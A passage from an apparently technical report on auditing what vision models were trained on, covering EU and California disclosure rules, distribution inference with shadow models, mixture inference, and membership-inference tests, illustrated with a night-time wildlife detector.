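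The documents also don't cover narrow vision models that generate nothing. The EU summary is only for general-purpose models and AB 2013 is only for generative ones, so neither applies to the forest-camera animal detector or to the pedestrian detectors in production cars, whose makers do not disclose their training data. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including some narrow ones, but the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

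### What a summary would need to contain

The table compares what the two laws require with what someone would want to know to predict a failure at night.

| Information | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and the main scraped websites; less detail for the rest | Sources or owners |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, as a range if preferred |
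| Share from each source | Not required | Not required |
| Lighting and camera type | Not required | Not required |
| Models used to make synthetic data | Names of models on the market; a description of others | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Model that the developer modified | Name | Not required |

The names of public datasets are the most useful entries, because an outsider can download the images and sort them into day and night with CLIP. But this only works if public datasets make up most of the training data. Let w be the share of the training images that the outsider can examine, and s the share of night images among those. The share of night images in the whole training data, q, then lies in the range

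w·s ≤ q ≤ w·s + (1 − w).

The lower limit applies if none of the unexamined images were taken at night, and the upper limit if all of them were. If the outsider can examine 40% of the images and finds that 2% of those were taken at night, q is between 0.8% and 60.8%. Counting more carefully does not narrow this range, because its width is 1 − w whatever the value of s.

The true figure is probably nearer the lower limit, since ordinary collections of web pictures contain similar things. But a developer may have bought a large amount of night-time footage, and the EU template requires little detail about licensed data. The template also does not require the exact mix, so w cannot be found from it.

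For a reader to predict from a summary how the animal detector will do at night, the summary would have to give the number of night images used at each stage of training, including repeats. It should also give separate figures for each animal and kind of camera, such as 12,000 colour pictures of foxes by day, 300 infrared pictures of foxes at night, and none of foxes at night with a white flash. The summary should state how many night frames were empty, so that a reader can check whether night frames usually contained an animal. It would also need an estimate of how many night labels were wrong, and a description of any artificially darkened copies of day pictures.

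A rough version of this would take little work. A developer that found 20 night pictures in a random sample of 1,000 training images could report that 2% of its training images were taken at night, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. A sample that small would contain too few foxes to show how many were photographed at night. Still, it would give a buyer more useful information about night pictures than anything either law requires.

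### Data inherited from other models

Even a good summary can miss data that reached the model through other models. Many vision-language models, for example, contain an image encoder that someone else trained, often a CLIP model. The encoder, e, turns a picture x into a list of numbers, and the rest of the model, h, produces the answer from that list:

f(x) = h(e(x)).

If the encoder gives the same numbers for a dark frame with a fox and a dark frame without one, then e(x₁) = e(x₂), and so f(x₁) = f(x₂) for every possible h. Training h on more night images then can't separate the two pictures unless the developer also retrains the encoder. In practice the numbers will usually differ a little, which makes the task hard instead of impossible. An inherited encoder can also help. If it was trained on plenty of night photographs, the model may work on dark images even if the developer's own data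 contains none.

Blind spots can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the answers of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher labels every night frame empty and the developer uses it to label 10,000 night frames, the developer can truthfully report 10,000 night images, but the student will learn to label them all empty. Plumb and colleagues created blind spots with the same kind of mislabelling. Synthetic images carry over gaps in a similar way. A generator that learned from few night photographs may produce few convincing ones, so adding a million of its images may hardly improve coverage of night scenes.

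The EU template covers some of this. If a developer used another general-purpose model to generate training data, including for distillation, it must name that model if it is on the market. If the model is not on the market, as with the developer's own internal models, the developer must describe it, but must describe its training data only if that data is known and relevant to someone's legal rights. A company that modifies an existing model so much that it becomes the provider of a new one must name the original, but its summary covers only the data used for the modification. To reconstruct the whole training curriculum, a reader therefore has to find the summary of each earlier model in turn, and can do so only until they reach a model whose developer has published nothing.

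### Four kinds of access for auditors

Even if a developer published every image, including those used for all the earlier models, the images would not determine how the model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the network's design, the training method and the settings. They therefore consider it often impossible to establish a system's behaviour conclusively from its training data alone. For example, the CLIP models trained on LAION-2B scored very differently from one another on rare concepts.

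Cen and Alur distinguish four kinds of access an auditor could have. The first, access to the training data, lets the auditor look for under-represented groups, compare the data with the conditions in which people will use the system, and check how the developer collected and cleaned it. They warn that a single published figure can mislead. Developers of language models often state a "knowledge cutoff", roughly the date of their most recent data, although a model's knowledge may be much more up to date on some subjects than on others. Similarly, a developer could report that 10% of its images show night scenes even though nearly all of them are city skylines.

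With access to the training procedure, an auditor can see what the developer optimised for, how it adjusted the settings and how it chose the final model. Cen and Alur's example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. This favoured emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor of the animal detector could find out how often the developer repeated night images during training, or that it chose the final version by average accuracy without separately checking accuracy on night images.

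The model skeleton, as Cen and Alur call it, is the network's design and the way the parts of a system fit together, without the trained weights. When X released the skeleton of its recommendation system, the public learned that about half of the posts the system selects come from accounts the user follows. The skeleton of an animal detector could show that the system shrinks every picture so much that a distant fox disappears, which would cause failures that no training data could fix.

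Finally, an auditor can have access to the trained model. This access is at least black-box, but it can also include the probability of each possible answer, permission to fine-tune the model, or the weights. The same data, procedure or design can yield different models, and only access to the trained model avoids this problem. This is Cen and Alur's main reason for making black-box access the minimum.

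Blind spots are easiest to find with both information about the training data and access to the trained model. If a summary of the data listed 12,000 pictures of foxes by day and 300 at night, a black-box evaluator would know to test foxes at night first, and a few hundred test pictures would show whether the model fails on them.

### Trade secrets

Developers object that their data, and the way they select and combine it, are part of what they sell. Competitors could copy a good data mix without paying for the experiments behind it. Cen and Alur describe the training procedure as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and warn that overly broad access could also help attackers. California's consumer privacy act does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets under its rules on risk assessments, and the European Commission left the exact data mix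 out of its template partly to protect such secrets.

Cen and Alur reply that black-box access avoids most of the conflict. An auditor can send in night pictures and record the answers without seeing the data or the code, and can use the same test on a competitor's model with a completely different design. This is a good answer for a buyer who wants to know whether a detector fails at night, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why it fails.

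Secrecy is also a weaker argument against publishing totals than against publishing the data. Nobody could work out from the number of night images in a training set which websites or suppliers they came from. A low number could embarrass a developer, but it wouldn't give away a trade secret. Blankvoort and colleagues add that if small open-source teams can publish a proper summary, well-funded companies can too. That shows the work is manageable, but not that disclosure is harmless, because a team that already gives its model away has fewer secrets to lose. A similar doubt applies to IBM's 95 points, since Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers.

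Developers can also share information without publishing it. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document certain information and give it to the authorities or to companies that build on their models. A company buying a vision model could ask for a count of night images under a confidentiality agreement, and refuse to buy if the developer can't provide the count.

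## Estimating the make-up of the training data from a model's errors

If a developer can't or won't count its night images, an auditor can try to estimate their share from the model itself. Estimating a statistical property of the training data from the trained model is called distribution inference, or property inference. Most of the research treats it as a threat to privacy, since an outsider could use it to learn, for example, what share of a hospital's records came from women. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that reveal training data, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) note that auditors could use the same methods to check whether a dataset under-represents some group.

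### A game with two candidates

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define distribution inference as a game between a trainer and an adversary (here, the auditor). Both know a general distribution of data, D, such as all pictures from forest cameras, and two ways of changing its make-up, G₀ and G₁. Suppose that 1% of the pictures in G₀(D) and 20% of those in G₁(D) were taken at night. The trainer flips a coin to choose between G₀(D) and G₁(D), draws a training set from the chosen distribution, trains a model M on it and gives the auditor access to M. The auditor must then say which distribution the training set came from.

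Let b be the trainer's choice (0 or 1) and b̂ the auditor's answer. The auditor's advantage is

Adv = |Pr[b̂ = 1 | b = 1] − Pr[b̂ = 1 | b = 0]|,

which is how much more often the auditor answers "20%" when that is true than when it is false. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Because the two candidates are equally likely, it also equals 2ω − 1, where ω is the share of correct answers. An auditor who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

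Accuracy is hard to compare across experiments, because telling 10% from 90% is much easier than telling 40% from 50%. Suri and Evans therefore convert it into an equivalent number of training samples: how many images would the auditor have to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well? If the candidates have shares α₀ and α₁, the answer is

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(r, s)),

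where r is the smaller share divided by the larger one, and s is the same ratio for the images without the property, (1 − larger share) / (1 − smaller share). An auditor who is right 95% of the time has learned the equivalent of about 3 images if the candidates are 50% and 100%, and of about 42 images if they are 50% and 52%.

### The loss test

The cheapest method requires no training at all. The auditor collects a set of test images from each candidate, S₀ and S₁, and picks the candidate on which the model is more accurate:

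b̂ = 1 if acc(M, S₁) > acc(M, S₀), and otherwise b̂ = 0.

Suri and Evans call this the loss test. The idea is that a model does best on data that resembles its training data. They warn that it can fail if one of the candidates is easier than the other, and this makes it useless for night images. In the example, S₀ contains 1% night images and S₁ contains 20%, so

acc(M, S₀) − acc(M, S₁) = 0.19 · (accuracy by day − accuracy by night).

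Any detector that does better by day than at night will therefore score higher on S₀, and the test will return 1% regardless of the detector's training data.

### The threshold test

To allow for differences in difficulty, the auditor can train comparison models, called shadow models, on data with each candidate make-up and measure how well they usually do. In the threshold test, Suri and Evans trained 50 shadow models per candidate and checked which of the two test sets better separated the two groups of models. They then found the accuracy that best divided the groups on that test set, and classified the audited model by whether its own accuracy was above or below that threshold.

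The test works with other measures of performance too. For night images, the gap between day and night accuracy is a sensible choice, because a generally better detector tends to be more accurate in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shadow detectors trained with 1% night images have an average gap of 30 points, and those trained with 20% an average gap of 12. In both groups the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The audited detector has a gap of 27 points. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this gap is under each candidate, is

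exp[((27 − 12)² − (27 − 30)²) / (2 · 5²)] = exp(4.32) ≈ 75.

The result favours 1% over 20% by about 75 to 1.

The auditor may not know the detector's architecture, or whether the developer used augmentation (altered copies of the training images, such as darkened ones). The shadow models then have to cover many possible designs, so their gaps vary more. If the standard deviation of the gaps doubles to 10, the exponent falls to a quarter of its value, and the ratio is exp(1.08), or about 3 to 1.

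An auditor who set the threshold at 21 points, halfway between the averages, would be right 96% of the time with a standard deviation of 5 and 82% of the time with a standard deviation of 10. By the formula above, the evidence is equivalent to at least 9 training images in the first case and at least 2.4 in the second. These are lower limits because the formula is derived from an upper limit on the accuracy possible with a given number of samples. Someone who counted the night images in a random sample of the training data would need a sample of about 22 images to be right 96% of the time.

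Under Bayes' rule, the auditor must also account for how likely each candidate was beforehand. If 20% was ten times as likely as 1% beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 75 in favour of 1% leaves odds of 7.5 to 1 for 1%, while a ratio of 3 leaves 20% about three times as likely.

The ratio compares only the candidates the auditor has named. If detectors trained with 5% night images had an average gap of 22 points, a gap of 27 would favour 1% over 5% by only 1.4 to 1. The auditor would have good evidence against 20% but almost none about whether the share was 1% or 5%.

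Treating an unknown architecture as extra scatter is also optimistic, because it assumes that the shadow models are right on average. Suppose the audited detector shrinks its images more than the shadow models do, and that this adds 12 points to the gap whatever the training data. The correct averages would then be 42 and 24, and a gap of 27 would favour 20% by 75 to 1. The auditor would report the opposite with the same confidence, and training more shadow models of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

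### Comparing outputs

Accuracy reduces each answer to right or wrong, although many models also give a probability for each class. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, use these probabilities to check which group of shadow models the audited model resembles. For a shadow model N and the audited model M, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

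D(N‖M) = average over test images x of Σ_c N(x)_c · log(N(x)_c / M(x)_c),

where N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to class c for image x. They pair N, from one candidate, with a shadow model P from the other, and calculate D(N‖M) − D(P‖M). A positive result means that M's outputs are closer to P's. Each pair of shadow models contributes one vote, so 50 models per candidate allow up to 2,500 votes.

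For example, suppose a dark frame contains a deer. A shadow detector trained with few night images gives "animal" a probability of 0.3, one trained with many gives 0.8, and the audited detector gives 0.4. The divergence between the audited detector and the shadow detector is 0.02 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so this frame is some evidence that the audited detector was trained with few night images. The accuracy-based tests would count the frame only as a miss.

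This method needs no more shadow models than the threshold test. If the audited model returns only its chosen label, the auditor can assign that label a probability of 0.99, with some loss of accuracy.

### Meta-classifiers on weights

An auditor with white-box access can look for traces of the training data in the model's weights. One way is to train a meta-classifier, a network that takes another model's weights as input and predicts which candidate that model came from. It learns from shadow models, and Suri and Evans used 800 per candidate. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what a network does, so the usual design adds up its results over all the neurons in a layer to make their order irrelevant. Suri and Evans extended this design to convolutional networks (the standard kind for images at the time) with up to eight layers.

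A meta-classifier can also estimate the share directly, so the auditor doesn't have to choose two candidates. Suri and Evans trained one on shadow models with many shares, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

### Results on faces and X-rays

Suri and colleagues compared the methods on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and RSNA Bone Age, a collection of hand X-rays. The auditor and the trainer used separate images from the same collection. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, at telling a training set in which 50% of the images had a property from one in which 20% did. Guessing gives 50%. The "classifier on outputs" is an older black-box method that trains a meta-classifier on the shadow models' outputs for a fixed set of images.

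| Images | Task of the model | Property | Threshold test | Classifier on outputs | Output comparison | Classifier on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Is the mouth open? | Wavy hair | 52.0 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 92.0 |
| Faces | Is the person smiling? | Female | 54.4 | 57.6 | 89.6 | 57.6 |
| Faces | Male or female? | Young | 50.3 | 52.6 | 86.4 | 81.0 |
| Faces | Is the mouth open? | High cheekbones | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 95.8 |
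| X-rays | Older than 11? | Female | 90.0 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| X-rays | Male or female? | Aged 11 or under | 95.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 66.0 |

On faces, the threshold test was barely better than guessing. Output comparison did well on three of the four face properties, but even 89.6% accuracy is only about as informative as drawing two images from the training set. An auditor who could draw 20 would know far more. On the X-rays, output comparison was almost always right, which is about as informative as drawing 20 images.

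This comparison doesn't include the loss test. In Suri and Evans's earlier experiments, its typical result on the X-rays was equivalent to 0.2 images, which would make it right about 65% of the time with the proportions in the table. But it was sometimes the best method. For the share of old people in the face data, it beat the meta-classifier on nearly all pairs of proportions. Across all their datasets, the threshold test beat the meta-classifier in about 30% of the experiments. Suri and Evans therefore recommend trying the tests that need little computation before training hundreds of shadow models.

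The direct estimates varied in accuracy as much as the two-way tests. The typical error (root mean squared error) was about 3 percentage points for the share of women in the X-ray data, 17 for the share of women in the face data, and 22 for the share of young people. Always answering 50% would give an error of about 32 points. The estimates were also biased towards 50%. A method with this bias will tend to overestimate the share of anything rare, which makes it bad for finding gaps in coverage. An error of 17 points is also far too large to distinguish 1% night images from 5%.

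Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report higher accuracies for a classifier on outputs in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*. They reached 89% on a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, and 96% when they also used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a model go wrong. But their shadow data, too, came from the same distribution as the audited model's training data.

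### Asymmetries and false successes

Equal differences in make-up are not equally easy to detect. In *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021), a shorter version of the work, the meta-classifier was better at telling 30% women from 50% in the X-ray data than at telling 70% from 50%. Detection also depends on which attribute the model predicts. When Suri and colleagues swapped the task and the property in the X-ray data, the weight-based classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 66.0% (see table), although the correlation between sex and age was the same.

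Suri and Evans could almost always recognise a training set without any women when the data were census records, where sex is one of the model's inputs. Their results on faces were far from perfect, even at such extremes. They suggest that a face model trained to recognise smiles may not represent sex explicitly.

The wavy-hair results partly fit this explanation. Wavy hair has almost no correlation with an open mouth, so a model gains little by using it, and the black-box methods found almost nothing. The weight-based classifier was still right 92% of the time, so the weights contained evidence that the outputs did not show. Among properties with a correlation above zero, a stronger correlation did not reliably make the property easier to infer. Darkness may be easier to infer than any of these properties because it changes the whole picture, and because night and day frames from a forest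 camera may differ in how likely they are to contain an animal.

It was much easier to infer the make-up of the training data from the X-ray models than from the face models, and Suri and Evans say they don't know why. One possible reason is that the trainer and the auditor used the same pretrained network to process the X-rays and trained only a small network on top, so the shadow models were very similar to the audited ones. Suri and colleagues tested this by letting the trainer train a whole network from scratch. The average accuracy of output comparison fell only from 96.7% to 91.2%, so the shared network can't be the main reason.

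Distribution inference sometimes appears to succeed because of differences unrelated to the property being inferred. In a study by Ganju and colleagues, a meta-classifier was 97% accurate at distinguishing models trained on census data with 38% women from models trained on data with 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced this result, but accuracy fell to 62% when they gave the auditor and the trainer separate records and kept training-set size and label balance the same. Similarly, an auditor trying to estimate the share of night images may instead be detecting a shortage of animals if the shadow datasets with few night images also contain fewer animals.

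### Auditing for under-represented groups

*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) adapts distribution inference for journalists and researchers who want to know whether a company's training data under-represents a group. The auditor names a normative distribution, which is what the training data should look like, such as equal numbers of young and old faces. The audit then tests the hypothesis that the training data came from that distribution, so the auditor does not need to guess what the company used.

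The auditor trains a shadow model on normative data, then trains a simple attack model to distinguish the audited model from the shadow model by their accuracy on batches of test images. If both models were trained on the same kind of data, they should be hard to distinguish. The auditor measures how much better the attack model does on one group than on the other. To find out how large this difference can get by chance, the auditor repeats the procedure many times, replacing the audited model with a stand-in that is also trained on normative data. The audit flags the real model if its difference is larger than 90% of those from the stand-ins, so it will wrongly flag about one in ten models trained on normative data.

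Juarez and colleagues compared this with a naive audit that flags a model whenever the accuracy gap between the groups is large. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The face models predicted whether a person was male or female, and the census models predicted income.

| Data | Make-up of the training data | Accuracy on the over-represented group | Accuracy on the other group | Flagged by the naive audit | Flagged by the full audit |
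|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | White faces only | 85.0 | 79.1 | 99 | 64 |
| CelebA | Young faces only | 95.4 | 92.4 | 99 | 100 |
| Census | Men only | 79.0 | 78.7 | 10 | 98 |
| Census | 90% men | 78.5 | 79.8 | 0 | 80 |
| Census | 80% men | 77.5 | 80.3 | 0 | 41 |
| Census | 60% men | 75.9 | 80.2 | 0 | 15 |

The full audit did much better than the accuracy gap alone on the census data, where the models were usually more accurate on women although women were under-represented. On UTKFace it did clearly worse. The face models also had no training images of the under-represented group. On the census data, the audit weakened quickly when a group was only under-represented rather than absent. When the training data was 60% men, it flagged 15% of models, hardly more than the 10% expected by chance.

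Juarez and colleagues also tested whether the audit responds to other changes in the training data. They kept the numbers of young and old faces equal but mixed faces from UTKFace into the CelebA data. The audit flagged 8% of these models, about the rate expected by chance, so the change of source did not lead it to report a shortage of one age group.

They conclude that under-representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accuracy gap. They did not measure how often a flagged model really has unrepresentative training data, since that depends on how common such data is among commercial models.

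Auditors of a wildlife detector could use the same procedure. The normative distribution would be the mix of day and night frames that the forest cameras take. The auditors could then reject the hypothesis that the developer trained the detector on a similar mix, but they could not estimate the true share of night images in the training data this way.

### Mixture inference for language models

Researchers on language models go further and try to estimate the whole mixture of sources in the training data. One method uses the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model. Most tokenizers are built by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore reflects how frequent the pairs were. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that 39% of the data for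 GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the data for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was computer code. However, a developer may train the tokenizer on a different mix of data than the model.

Another approach is to estimate the make-up of the training data from text the model generates. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) gave each model a single random token to start from, generated 2,048 passages, and used a classifier to assign them to sources such as books, Wikipedia and code. For most sources, the resulting proportions were close to those in the training data.

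The classifier's mistakes can distort these proportions. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by measuring how often the classifier confuses each pair of sources on text of known origin, then finding the mixture that best explains its outputs. The overlap between the estimated and true mixtures was 79% to 95% with six broad categories and 62% to 66% with seventeen, but only 30% with 87 programming languages. The auditor also has to list the categories in advance. *WARP* (2026) instead tries to recover the mixture from a model's weights.

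The nearest equivalent for vision is to sort the pictures an image generator produces. *PriSampler* (2023) describes how an outsider could use the output of a diffusion model (a common type of image generator) to estimate the share of its training images that have a certain property, such as a particular gender. According to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), experiments found diffusion models consistently vulnerable to this. Suri and Evans also mention earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who studied GANs, an older type of generator, using shadow generators trained on data of known make-up.

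The correction for the classifier's mistakes would work for pictures too. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of night pictures but also labels 5% of day pictures as night. If it labels 9% of a generator's pictures as night, their true share q satisfies

0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.09,

so q is 4.7%, about half of what the uncorrected count suggests. This is the share in the generator's output. It matches the share in the training data only if the generator reproduces the mix it learned from, and many generators make whatever a text prompt asks for.

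Auditors have to rely on shadow models to estimate the make-up of the training data for models that only recognise things, such as animal detectors. These models don't generate pictures that auditors could sort, and they usually have nothing like a tokenizer's list of merges, since many vision networks cut each picture into equal squares.

### Closed foundation models

Distribution inference works best when the auditor can nearly recreate the developer's training process. This is rarely possible with a company's general-purpose vision model, such as a closed CLIP model trained on billions of web images.

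The auditor must name candidate distributions, and "1% night images" doesn't fully describe one. The night images could be city skylines or infrared frames, and shadow models trained on skylines would be a poor guide to a model trained on infrared frames. The auditor can avoid guessing two numbers by estimating the share directly or testing only a normative distribution, but must still decide what kind of night images to put in the shadow data.

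Suitable data is also hard to get. In Suri and Evans's face experiments, the auditor had 22,000 images from the same collection as the trainer's 36,000. Nobody outside the company has a separate portion of its web crawl to use this way. An auditor could use public web data instead, but Liu and He's results suggest that it would differ from the company's secret crawl in many ways besides the share of night images.

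The shadow models are also expensive to train. Output comparison still works with fewer of them. For the share of women in the face data, its average accuracy over a range of proportions was 73.9% with five shadow models per candidate, 85.3% with 50 and 89.2% with 400. But even five for each of two candidates means ten pretraining runs, which few auditors could afford for a large model.

Smaller shadow models would take less compute to train but could make the estimate wrong. When Suri and colleagues used shadow models that relied on a pretrained face network to audit models trained from scratch, average accuracy on the same task dropped from 85.3% to 71.0%, equivalent to going from about three training images to half an image. Network size can also matter a lot, as it did for CLIP models on rare concepts. If small models have larger day-night gaps than big ones trained on the same data,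 an auditor who calibrates on small models will overestimate how many night images a big model was trained on.

The developer's other choices also make these estimates less certain. Suri and Evans say it is unclear how augmentation affects distribution inference. Suri and colleagues found that adding noise during training does little to hide the make-up of the data, but resampling can hide it very effectively. Resampling to improve accuracy, as Liang and colleagues did, may therefore also hide the original proportions.

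The prospects are better for narrow models fine-tuned from a public network. Salem and colleagues count knowledge of that network as a form of "grey-box" access, between black-box and white-box. The auditor can start every shadow model from the same network, which keeps the pretraining data the same, and repeat only the fine-tuning. For a detector like that of Hashemi and colleagues, training 50 shadow models per candidate would take about four days if each took an hour. The auditor would still need forest-camera pictures similar to the developer's, and could only estimate the make-up of the fine-tuning data.

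## Testing whether particular images were used in training

An auditor may want to know whether a developer trained a model on particular night photographs, such as those in a public wildlife dataset. Membership inference means deciding whether a given image or record was part of a model's training data. It tests individual images, whereas distribution inference estimates proportions. Images in the training data are called members, and all others non-members.

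Training reduces a model's errors on the training images, so the model tends to fit them slightly better than similar images it wasn't trained on. Membership tests try to detect this difference. Most tests for vision-language models measure confidence. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give every possible token a probability. The auditor gives the model an image, asks for a description, and checks the probabilities the model gave the tokens it wrote. Min-K%, for example, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens. This average should be higher if the image was used in training. The method works best on the caption used in training, but auditors seldom have that caption.

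Other tests compare the embeddings of an image and its text, which should match more closely if the model learned them as a pair. A third approach is to ask a question the model is unlikely to answer correctly unless it was trained on the image. An auditor with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which describe how training on the image now would change the weights.

### Thresholds and false positives

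Most of these tests give each image x a score s(x), and the auditor calls the image a member of the training set if s(x) is above a threshold t. The auditor needs images of known status to choose t. Lowering t raises both the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged). Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 50% is chance level and 100% is perfect.

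A higher AUC does not always make a test more useful. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten older methods on BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Zlib had a higher AUC than Min-K++ (60.9% against 53.5%), but at a false-positive rate of 5% it found only 2.3% of the members, while Min-K++ found 23.5%.

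Average accuracy is misleading when few of the tested images were used in training. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training data, with a test that detects half of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 50 training photographs and 495 others. The test is right about 94.6% of all the photographs, but wrong about more than nine in ten of the photographs it flags. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, it would be right about roughly five in six of them.

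### Members and non-members that look different

To measure these rates, researchers need members and non-members that differ only in membership. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two widely used test sets don't meet this requirement. In the first, the members are COCO photographs, which date from before 2014, and the non-members are Flickr photographs from 2024 or later. In the second, the members are LAION images, and the non-members are images that DALL-E generated from the same captions.

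Zhu, Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 300 images from each set to tell members from non-members. This classifier never queried the model under audit, so it could not detect any trace of training. Its AUC on new images was still 99.1% on the first set and 87.4% on the second, higher than that of most membership tests. The two halves of the first set differ in their subjects, with more wildlife in COCO and more man-made objects in the recent photographs. In the second set the subjects match, but the generated pictures differ in fine texture.

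They then tried the membership tests on pairs of image collections where the models had trained on both or neither. Finally, they built a fair test from COCO's random split into training and test images. The table shows the AUC, in percent, of MaxRényi-K%, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The version shown uses the tokens of the auditor's instruction.

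| Images to tell apart | Members | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo | Cambrian-1 | Image-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO and recent Flickr | COCO only | 66.6 | 48.3 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 99.1 |
| LAION and DALL-E | LAION only | 71.8 | 78.7 | 54.5 | 94.9 | 87.4 |
| COCO and LAION | both | 84.8 | 66.0 | 82.0 | 54.8 | 97.3 |
| Recent Flickr and DALL-E | neither | 79.9 | 90.5 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 99.6 |
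| COCO training and test images | training images only | 51.5 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 49.0 |

The test often did better when none of the images had been used in training than when some had. On the fair COCO split it was close to chance, and no other method had an AUC above 57%. The earlier successes are therefore poor evidence that these tests detect training data. An auditor can make the same mistake by setting a threshold using images that look different from the suspected ones.

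Access to the models' internal activations helped little. Classifiers trained on them reached an AUC of at most 65% on the COCO split. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute the weak traces partly to developers often training large models on each image only once, among a vast number of others. They got better results after fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on a small dataset. The AUC was 61% to 65% after ten passes through the data, and 75% to 79% after only three passes with the true training text.

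### Naming the film

*DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's answers instead of its probabilities. The researchers show a vision-language model a frame from a film and ask for the title, without offering options. A model that has never seen the film is unlikely to guess the title, so false positives should be rare.

Duarte and colleagues' test set has 140 frames from each of 100 films. The films suspected of being in the training data are mostly box-office hits from 2022 or earlier, and the clean ones came out after the models' training data ended. For each film, 100 frames show main characters and 40 "neutral" ones show things like landscapes, objects or minor characters. To control for the audited model's knowledge of the plot, they had another model describe each frame in words, and asked the audited model to name the film from the description alone. A stricter version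 of the test discards a frame if the model names the film from both the picture and the description.

The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right film from a neutral frame, in percent.

| Method | Suspect films | Clean films |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| Picture, choosing from four titles | 72.1 | 41.0 |
| Picture, free answer | 33.8 | 0.2 |
| Picture, free answer, stricter version | 22.6 | 0.2 |

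When models chose from four titles, they gave many correct answers for films they could not have seen, probably because they could rule out the titles they recognised. Asking them to name the film without options nearly eliminated this problem. When Duarte and colleagues combined the frames of each film, this stricter test separated suspect films from clean ones with an average AUC of 92.8% across four large models, using only neutral frames.

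The criticism of mismatched sets applies here too, since the clean films are all newer than the suspect ones. The descriptions alone gave an average AUC of 85.8%, because the models' training text included writing about *Frozen* but little or nothing about films released after training. The AUC is therefore weak evidence of whether the models trained on the frames. The rise from 12.8% to 33.8% when GPT-4o is given the picture is better evidence of visual knowledge, but that knowledge could come from trailers, posters and stills on the web. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed that the suspect films were in the training data.

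Duarte and colleagues compared the models with ten people to see whether such indirect knowledge is enough. The participants named 19.0% of neutral frames from films they had seen and 2.3% from films they had not. This makes lucky guessing unlikely, but a model trained on the web may have seen far more stills from a film than a person who never watched it.

They also tried the method on COCO images, which many developers are known to have used in training. GPT-4o gave the right answer for 41.3% of them. This doesn't show how much of the success came from recognising COCO's style, because there is no rate for similar images from outside the training data to compare it with.

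The method is hard to use for night photographs, which rarely have a title that a model could have learned. An auditor could instead ask which dataset a forest picture came from, but a model might answer correctly without having seen the picture, because it recognises the dataset's style from other images. The method can't be used on an animal detector that only answers "animal" or "empty", because the detector can't name a title or a dataset.

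### Comparing gradients

GradAudit, the method of Zhu, Tang and colleagues, requires the weights, along with some images and captions that the auditor knows were in the training data and some that were not. By default, it uses 200 such reference examples. For each one, the auditor computes the gradients in the last few layers and cuts them into slices, one for each row and column of the weight matrices. The next step is to average each slice over the known members, and keep only the slices in which members resemble this average more than non-members do. The score of a new image and caption x is

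s(x) = average over the kept slices k of cos(g_k(x), ḡ_k),

where g_k(x) is the gradient of x in slice k, ḡ_k is the average for the known members, and cos is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high score means that x would change the weights in much the same way as the known members would.

The table shows the results, in percent. The last column gives the highest AUC among the ten older methods.

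| Model | Members from | Non-members from | AUC | Members found at 5% false positives | Best older AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | PMC-OA | ROCO | 66.5 | 23.8 | 60.9 |
| LLaVA-Med | PMC-OA | ROCO | 66.1 | 13.5 | 63.9 |
| PubmedCLIP | ROCO | ROCO | 81.0 | 26.3 | 61.6 |
| BLIP-ITM | COCO | COCO | 87.2 | 49.2 | 59.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | COCO | COCO | 63.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 |
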